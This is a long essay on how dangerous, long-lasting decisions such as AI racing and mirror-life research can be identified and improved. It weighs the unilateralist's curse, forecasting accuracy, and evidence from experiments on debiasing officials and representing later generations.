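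Experiments differ on how much overconfidence leads people to enter markets. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had players decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. More people entered when skill determined the winners than when chance did, especially if they had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Most of the sessions included only men. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the game with 59 men and 59 women, but volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often. Their second experiment, which used an addition task, found no effect of self-selection.

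Newcomers may also draw the wrong lesson from successful companies. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) found strong evidence from an investment game that people who learn from others' results ignore how those results were selected.

The heads of the leading AI companies do not simply think the danger is small. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, OpenAI called for a slower race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*), and Altman and Amodei both called for a slowdown that week (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). A taste for risk may not fully explain racing either, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in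 an Idealised AI Race Experiment* concludes that risk preference alone does not explain unsafe development.

Racers may instead be too optimistic about themselves. Tan reads public arguments by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as claims that each speaker's own company would handle AI more safely than its rivals, and these claims cannot all be right. One confident racer may be enough to keep the others racing, as in the earlier example of two sides that disagree about the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state pauses only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above its own threshold.

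### Mistaken correctors

People who step in to stop a dangerous act are also self-selected. They tend to be the ones who think most highly of their own plans, and some of them will have overestimated those plans. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a hypothetical case in which ten organisations want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter morally. Each is right 90% of the time about whether a plan would help. If their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will support a harmful plan despite its good intentions, as with the ten developers in the earlier example.

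The founding of OpenAI may be a real example of a correction that sped up what its founders feared. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to Michigan Public (2026), Musk testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had not seemed alarmed enough about the risks, and that this convinced him of the need for a nonprofit laboratory. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI after weeks of discussing their fears about who would control AI. OpenAI became one of the leaders in the race to develop it. Musk later started xAI, which Tan describes as an attempt to correct OpenAI and Google.

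This evidence has limits. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, so he had an interest in how the jury saw the company's origins. Nobody knows how quickly or carefully Google would have worked without these competitors, and OpenAI's safety research may have offset some of the added danger.

In 1939, Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody, but after war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project. They probably give him too much responsibility, because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls separately made the case for a bomb to the British government in 1940. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though his fear was reasonable when he acted on it.

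In 1979 an American magazine, The Progressive, published the working principle of the hydrogen bomb to weaken nuclear secrecy. Its staff accepted that this might help more countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were wrong.

Governments have also done harm in response to false alarms. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, but many governments shared his fear of overpopulation. In 1976–77 Indian officials sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. For every 100,000 people vaccinated, about one extra person developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Vaccination may still have been a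 sensible precaution, given what officials knew, but forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if Ehrlich's forecast had been right.

We cannot use a list of such cases to estimate how often interveners are wrong, because failed interventions leave visible victims, while a successful warning can look unnecessary when the disaster never happens.

### Who has the right to decide?

People who correctly identify a danger may still have no right to override others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a solution one party imposes can be illegitimate even if that party predicts its effects correctly. The argument concerns AI systems, but it applies to people too.

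A vote among those able to act is not enough. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three parties favour an act, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Such a vote can also leave out people who never developed the ability to act because they thought the act was wrong. A vote among AI companies, for instance, would exclude anyone who had refused to build advanced AI because of its dangers.

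For the same reason, an agreement among AI companies to slow down is not public consent. Amodei has asked the US government to mediate such cooperation or at least enable it. But many people suspect the companies of ulterior motives, as Yildirim reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Elected politicians disagree too. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could help China, while Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight.

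Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, but stopping a developer from endangering others is not, because the developer has no special right to take risks with their lives. A risk that most living people want to take is a harder case. In Bostrom's model of what is best for living people, they should accept a 19% risk of death in return for much longer lives. A government that refused that risk for the sake of later generations would be settling a conflict between them and living people, and only living people can vote.

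Democratic consent to a risk requires at least that voters know about it and that their representatives can refuse it. The first atomic test met neither condition. People who do not exist yet cannot consent even through a fully informed vote, so a majority of living people cannot authorise a risk for them as it can for itself.

Leaving the default in place also imposes a risk without consent, as supporters of intervention can point out. In the launch example, launching now exposes everyone to an extra 4.5 percentage points of risk, and nobody has asked later generations. The default therefore needs a justification too, but that does not give any particular person the authority to change it. If everyone who was sure of being right could override the rest, the most confident would again decide for everyone.

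People who think a decision is dangerous can publish their evidence, campaign, go to court or refuse to take part, as Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos. A pause that a legislature imposes is more coercive, but voters can still have it lifted, whereas they have no such chance with secret sabotage. Ellsberg broke the law, but his leak left the decision about the war with voters and Congress, who could ignore what he had revealed. By contrast, no later vote could make the hydrogen bomb design in The Progressive's article secret again.

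## How can a bad decision be spotted before it is made?

Campaigns, court cases and new laws take years, so people who want to stop a dangerous decision have to find it long before anyone makes it. They could search in five steps.

1. List the coming decisions whose effects could last. Most candidates drop out here, because their effects would fade or because someone else would soon do the same thing.
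2. State the default choice precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "This company will release its next system by June without outside tests" is a usable default, but "the industry will be reckless" is too vague.
3. Name the likely source of failure: a judgment error, an externality, a collective action problem or the unilateralist's curse. If none of them fits, the decision-maker may simply know more than the critic.
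4. Estimate the chance that the default is wrong, meaning that another available option would be better in expectation for everyone affected.
5. Check whether anyone can change the decision. This depends on who makes it, what would lead them to choose differently and how much time is left.

A simple formula can combine the answers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

Value of intervening = qsL − (1 − q)fM − c

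Here q is the chance that the default is wrong, s is the chance that intervening would correct it, and L is the loss that a correction would avoid. If the default is right, intervening has a chance f of spoiling it, which would cause a loss of M. The attempt uses resources worth c.

Suppose s and f are both 5%, L is 100, M is 40 and c is 0.5. If the default is 60% likely to be wrong, intervening is worth 3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.7. If it is only 20% likely to be wrong, intervening is worth 1 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. The break-even point is

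q = (fM + c)/(sL + fM)

which is about 36% in this example. If the chance of correcting the default fell from 5% to 2%, the break-even point would rise to 62.5%, and a decision that was 60% likely to be wrong would no longer be worth the effort. That chance depends partly on the source of failure, since a report on the danger would do little for two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma.

Critics can easily forget M, the harm from a mistaken correction. Suppose someone raises L to 10,000 because the default could damage the whole future, but leaves M at 40. The break-even point falls to 0.5%, so almost any suspicion would justify intervening. But a mistaken correction could also do lasting damage, for instance by blocking a technology that would have prevented a catastrophe. If M is also 10,000, the break-even point is just over 50%.

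### Looking for the error

Meyer and Kunreuther offer the behavioural risk audit for judgment errors. Planners usually start with the size of a risk, design protective measures and hope that people adopt them. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that they should reverse this order and start with the reasons people may not act. The audit is a table that links each of the six biases to the mistake it causes and a possible remedy. The table below condenses their example for floods.

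| Bias | Likely mistake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Rejecting protection with a high upfront cost | Long-term loans, with lower premiums for safer homes |
| Amnesia | Letting insurance lapse | Multi-year policies that renew automatically |
| Optimism | Seeing insurance as too expensive | Stating the risk over a longer period |
| Inertia | Putting off the decision | Making protection the default |
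| Simplification | Not knowing the local risk | Clearer information, with examples of what a flood does |
| Herding | Not insuring because the neighbours don't | Seals of approval for protected homes |

To counter optimism, Meyer and Kunreuther suggest stating a risk over a longer period, which requires careful arithmetic. They describe a yearly risk of 1 in 100 as a greater than 1-in-4 chance over 25 years, but the correct figure is 22%.

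A review of Meyer and Kunreuther's book notes that researchers still have much to test in this field. The audit also covers only one of the four sources of failure. For example, it would miss a company that knows the danger exactly but launches because its rival will, since that company has none of the six biases.

Assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, helps with defaults that rest on a doubtful belief. Planners write down the plan and identify its load-bearing assumptions, the ones that would force them to change the plan if they proved false. For each one that could fail, they choose a *signpost* (an event that would show it failing), an action that might keep it true, and a hedge in case it fails anyway.

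American missile policy around 1960 shows how this might work. A load-bearing assumption was that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first type of intercontinental missile. Satellite photographs were an obvious signpost. Extra factory capacity was a reasonable hedge, because it would have let the United States catch up quickly if the Soviets had built more missiles. A written plan of this kind would have required a review in September 1961, when the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply, and supporters of the build-up would have had to justify it another way.

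Simulation games are better suited to finding problems that arise between rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI's possible futures in which players act for governments and companies. The facilitators found that AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold.

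A game can reveal a move that nobody had put on the list of coming decisions, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely that move is. The designers choose the rules, the players risk nothing, and these findings come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled experiment. If agreements collapse in most sessions, that is a reason to check a real draft treaty for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how likely the treaty is to fail.

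### Which questions are worth asking?

Most people cannot directly estimate the chance that a decision will end in catastrophe in 2080, but they may find it easier to say which events by 2030 would change their minds. In a *conditional forecast*, someone estimates the chance of an earlier event, then the chance of the catastrophe if that event happens and if it does not.

A good question is one whose answer would probably change the estimate a lot. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Let p be the current estimate, r the chance that the answer is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the estimates after a yes and a no.

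Value of information = H(p) − rH(p₁) − (1 − r)H(p₀)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

H is 1 when x is 50% and falls to 0 as x approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose the current estimate is 50%. A question that is equally likely to move it to 80% or 20% has a value of 0.28. Another question has a 2% chance of moving the estimate to 99% and otherwise moves it to 49%. Its value is 0.019, because it will probably barely change the estimate.

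McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term forecasts, and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

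The sample was only eight people, all of them fairly sceptical about the danger. The question they found most informative was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. The answer might come too late to change the decision that led to the deaths. Someone choosing warning signs therefore has to weigh how soon a question will be answered as well as how much the answer would reveal.

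The method is also slow and expensive, and language models were not much help in tests by Dai and colleagues. The researchers asked eight models for questions whose answers would be informative about 293 events with active betting markets, then measured how far the market price moved when each question resolved. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Models with greater general capability did better (a correlation of 0.90), so newer ones may have improved on these results.

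Information can also be interesting without being useful. In the screening example, intervening is worth 1.0 if q is 50%. Suppose a study would move q to either 80% or 20% with equal probability. Intervening is worth 3.1 at 80%, and doing nothing is better at 20%, so the average value with the study is 1.55. The study is worth the difference, 0.55, which is slightly more than the intervention costs. A study that could only move q to 45% or 55% would be worth nothing, because intervening would be right in both cases.

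### How accurate are forecasts?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated short-term and long-term risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

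This disagreement matters for real choices. In one version of Jones's model, with 10% growth and γ at 3, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1.9%, which is below the experts' median but above the superforecasters' median.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

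| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts,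 but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Later forecasts may also have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). That was 14 years before the deadline, though one early success does not refute a 60% forecast.

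AI systems have become good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, losing to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are weak.

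ForecastBench, another comparison, gives similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute extrapolated their scores. Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August. An entrant could therefore do well by copying the market price.

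### Why months of accuracy prove little about catastrophes

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked for the average American petrol price in April and how March would rank in the record of global temperatures. Forecasters could look up decades of data and learned within months how well they had done. They have neither advantage when judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, nobody has yet shown that people can reliably do much better than chance on complex or vague questions, or on events more than a few years away.

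A forecaster can also score well for the wrong reason. Predicting that nothing would change did well in the 2022 tournament, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicted no change would have an excellent record until the first catastrophe, which they would fail to predict.

Even waiting until 2100 would not settle whether the experts or the superforecasters were right about the risk of extinction from AI. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to revise the estimate, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Suppose we now think that the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the true risk. If humanity survives, the probability that the lower figure was right rises from 50% to only 0.9962/(0.9962 + 0.97), or 50.7%.

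The Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-term accuracy of the tournament's participants with their beliefs about long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more worried participants had about the same short-term record as the less worried ones, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose judgment about the long run to trust.

Forecasts are more useful for other parts of the procedure. Skilled forecasters can estimate when a laboratory will reach a certain capability, whether a parliament will pass a bill, or how many missiles a rival will have next year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to imagine several distant futures and then forecast clusters of early events that would show which one was approaching. For the chance of the catastrophe itself, it is safer to run the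 formula with both a low and a high estimate. If both results favour intervening, disagreement about the chance doesn't affect the decision.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists recently identified a dangerous decision without a forecasting tournament. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of each. No such organism exists, but chemists have learned to make mirror proteins, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. Some biologists are also trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch. If both efforts succeed, someone could combine them to make a mirror bacterium.

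The danger comes from the same property that makes the drugs attractive. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many of the viruses and microbes that attack bacteria find their targets the same way. A mirror bacterium might escape most of these attacks. If it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it might spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it.

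In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this argument in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. The scientists called for researchers, funders, governments, companies and the public to discuss the danger before then. They also recommended that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders should refuse to support such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Kate Adamala, the first author, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

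The case does well at every step of the procedure. The effects of a release could be permanent. By default, laboratories would have kept working towards a mirror cell because it was an interesting problem. The likely failures were a judgment error, since few people had considered the danger, and the unilateralist's curse, since a single optimistic laboratory could be enough to build one. Only a few groups had the skills to try, and they depended on grants, so funders had a good chance of stopping them. There were also at least ten years left to act.

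An unnecessary ban would also have done unusually little harm. Researchers can make individual mirror molecules without making an organism, so most of the expected medical benefits would remain. If M were 4 instead of 40 in the screening example, with everything else the same, the break-even value of q would fall from 36% to 13%. People who thought mirror bacteria would probably be harmless could still support a ban.

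Some scientists thought the warning was one-sided. In January 2025, the American Association of Immunologists reported one researcher's complaint that it included too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe cause disease, and which existing drugs might work (AAI, 2025). The objection concerns how much harm a release would do. To reverse the warning's conclusion, critics would have to show that these defences were dependable for wildlife and crops as well as for people in hospital.

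The response since then has mostly been statements and guidance. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government regulation.

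In February 2026, the World Health Organization explained why mirror life could plausibly do catastrophic harm, and supported work on useful mirror molecules but not on mirror organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). In March, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. In June, some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026). Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed that there had been no immediate moratorium.

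Voluntary restraint is a weak defence against the unilateralist's curse because it stops only those who agree to it. According to BBC Science Focus, a bioterrorist, a rogue state or a curious scientist might build a mirror cell anyway. The public warning about mirror cells may even have given some of them the idea. A private warning could have reached funders, but it could not have started a worldwide discussion, and the research that leads towards a mirror cell was already public.

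A ban would be easier to enforce if inspectors could recognise mirror organisms. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that a way to detect them may now exist. But if an organism can reproduce, detecting it after a release might be too late, so funders and governments would still need to watch the steps that lead to a mirror cell.

It is too early to say whether the warning has prevented anything. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years before scientists might be able to create mirror life, so nobody would have done it by now even without the warning. The clearest change so far is the decision to stop by Adamala, a scientist who had studied the danger closely. The warning will face a harder test when a laboratory that does not share these fears has nearly all the parts it needs.

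## What helps decision-makers choose better for later generations?

Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell after studying the danger. Other decision-makers may need something besides information, such as training, a different voting rule or a tool that does the arithmetic for them. Nobody has tracked the effects of any of these remedies for long enough to see whether later generations benefited. The most direct evidence comes from governments that changed a real policy. Experiments in which people played for money provide less direct evidence, and classroom exercises and questions about imaginary programmes provide the least direct.

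### Showing officials the evidence

In late 2016, Brazil's newly elected mayors met for a training convention in Brasília. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) used the meeting to test whether research changes what governments do. From a sample of 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people, the researchers randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials of such letters, including one in Peru where a simple reminder raised payment by 10%.

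Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received an invitation. In the uninvited group, 32% of towns were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so comparing them with other mayors would be misleading. Researchers avoid this by comparing everyone they invited with everyone they did not, then scaling up the difference to account for the invited mayors who did not attend.

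Effect of attending = effect of the invitation / increase in attendance due to the invitation

A 10-point effect of attending therefore means that the invitation itself changed policy in about 4% of towns. That is close to the 5% chance of success in the earlier screening example, but the mayors' decision was much easier to change. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money during the mayor's own term. A mayor who wanted more revenue and did not know about the letters was making a judgment error, which information can correct. Protecting later generations usually requires present voters to give something up, and a talk about research does not change that.

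It is also unclear how much the research itself mattered. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

In a separate experiment on programmes for young children, which cost more and take longer to pay off, 764 officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of one study. On average they moved their estimates towards the study's finding, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The experiment ended there, so we don't know whether any of them went on to fund such a programme.

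Officials can accept an experiment's finding and still resist experimentation. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List showed policymakers that a widely used programme did not work. The policymakers, who had been too optimistic about the programme, lowered their estimates but also became less interested in running experiments.

Governments often ignore the results of their own policy tests. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of *nudges*, which are small changes in how a choice or message is presented. The cities later adopted a tested nudge in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. The biggest factor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city was already sending. Cities adopted 67% of these changes, compared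 with 12% of those that required a new message. Someone who wants a ministry to weigh long-term risks may therefore do better to add a question to a form that officials already fill in than to propose a new kind of report.

Effects also tend to be smaller in large programmes than in published studies. In 2022 DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American nudge units. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the units' trials. They attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, since small studies tend to reach a journal only if they happen to find a large effect. The Brazilian trial was large, so its result may shrink less, but it would still be risky to plan a national programme on the assumption that the first published effect will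 hold.

### Votes and imaginary descendants

Sometimes people knowingly take too much from those who come later. In 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues designed a game about this, the *intergenerational goods game*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Later groups cannot repay the players for holding back.

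When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most were willing to take a sustainable share, but a minority took far more. In another version, players voted on how much each would take, and the median vote applied to everyone. Those groups consistently preserved the pool.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose each player has a two-thirds chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20. If they choose individually, one player taking 20 brings the total to 60, so the pool survives only if all five take 10. The chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. With a median vote, only three players need to want 10, and the chance rises to 79%. The real groups did better than this, partly because voting reassured players who were willing to take less only if others did too.

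Voting failed when the result bound only some of the players, because the others could still empty the pool. A vote among AI developers would have the same weakness if it left out a leading developer. Voting also depends on a majority wanting to leave something for later generations. American voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness, so a real electorate might sometimes vote to use up shared resources.

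In a 2017 experiment in Japan, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested the effect of giving later generations a representative. Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the groups after them. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later generations. The representative had no veto and no new facts, so the change must have come from the discussion. However, some participants may have chosen what they guessed the researchers wanted. The stakes were also only a few dollars, which are easier to give up than a lead over a rival.

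The Japanese town of Yahaba used a similar method in 2015 to plan for the year 2060. Groups of residents who spoke for themselves concentrated on existing problems, while groups who imagined they were living in 2060 proposed more demanding long-term projects. This was a planning exercise, not a controlled trial of what the town later did.

A few countries have created a standing office to help decision-makers consider later generations. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001, who could delay bills by asking for time to assess them, but it let the office lapse after one term. Hungary set up an independent commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. The Welsh commissioner, established under a 2015 law, has lasted longer but can only advise public bodies and review their work.

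The best-known Welsh case is a plan for a motorway around Newport. The commissioner opposed it, and the First Minister rejected it in 2019 although a planning inspector had recommended approval. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have decided the same way without the commissioner. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies could give examples of working differently because of the law, but needed to apply it more consistently. This evidence does not show how many decisions changed. The histories of the three offices suggest that present politicians can abolish any office that obstructs them on behalf of people who have no vote.

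### Training against bias

Training is meant to improve the decision-makers themselves. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments run for an American intelligence research agency, each on three biases. One of these was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The 481 participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The game led players into biased judgments, then showed them their mistakes. The table shows how far participants' bias scores fell.

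| | Straight after training | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

These effects are large for an hour of training, but they come from comparing the same people before and after it. No group went without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. About a fifth of the participants also dropped out before the final test. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

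A better score on a test is useful only if people also decide better when nobody has reminded them about bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* with 290 graduate students at a French business school. The students played the game from the first experiment either before or after a seemingly unrelated class exercise, which imitated the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the exercise, they ran a racing team and had to either enter a race or withdraw at a guaranteed loss. Students who compared two separate graphs could see that the engine was almost sure to fail in the cold.

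Of the untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had already played the game, which is still a majority. The printed abstract describes the difference as a 29% reduction, but the raw figures and the abstract on the journal's website both give 19%.

The students also chose their own training sessions, so the order in which they trained was not random. Those who trained early scored higher on a short test of careful thinking, perhaps because of the game or because more careful students signed up sooner. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect persisted after they adjusted for that test and for grades. It was also at least as large among students who trained within three days before or after the exercise, who should have been more alike. These results make self-selection a less likely explanation, but only a randomised trial could rule it out. In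 an article for PsyPost, *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers noted that the finding rests on a single field experiment.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 56 analysts who had helped write a European government's assessment of risks such as floods and nuclear accidents. These analysts were more than half of the country's experts in this work. The researchers also trained 116 students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students before the training, and the 40-minute session reduced it by a similar amount in both groups. The change accounted for about 11% of the relevant variation in scores. But the researchers retested people straight after the session, there was again no untrained group, and nobody checked whether the next national risk assessment was better.

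A review of the whole field is less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. It found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Every trial's methods had a high or unclear risk of bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' own summary, adds that games worked better than lectures but that confirmation bias hardly changed, which fits poorly with the results from France.

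*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training or in a realistic new setting. It found twelve, only one of which tested people in a new setting, and concluded that there was too little evidence that training improves real-life decisions.

The training that Morewedge and colleagues tested targeted six biases, but not myopia or the neglect of large numbers, which matter most for later generations. Training can also correct only errors of judgment. A cheap course is worth offering to officials who assess risks, but relying on it would be a mistake.

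### Making large effects look large

Changing how numbers are presented to officials may be easier than changing how officials think. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal employees the most they would pay for each of six hypothetical programmes. The study had 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The programmes varied at random in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they improved the final outcome or only a step towards it. Toma and Bell combined these features into a single measure of impact, in person-years of benefit.

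They then estimated the *elasticity* of the officials' valuations, which is ε in

V = k × Iᵋ

where V is what an official would pay, I is the impact and k is a constant. If ε is 1, ten times the impact is worth ten times the money. The officials' figure was 0.33, so they would pay only about twice as much.

Toma and Bell tested two aids. One was a calculator that turned the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The other showed two programmes side by side instead of one at a time.

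| | Elasticity | Extra pay for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| Calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |
| Full proportion | 1 | 10 times as much |

An official may have good reasons not to pay in full proportion to a programme's impact, such as a limited budget. But a calculator made officials more sensitive to impact using only numbers they already had, so part of their original insensitivity came from the difficulty of the sum. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also reports that officials who were more familiar with the type of programme were more sensitive to its impact, but that those with more experience of evaluation were not.

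The programmes were imaginary, so the aids may do less in a real budget meeting with lobbyists and a deadline. But they cost little to try, and they address one reason why people undervalue lasting effects. For example, a ministry could show a project that helps people for 50 years next to one that helps the same number for five. The calculator counts later generations only if whoever sets it up includes them.

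### Advice from AI

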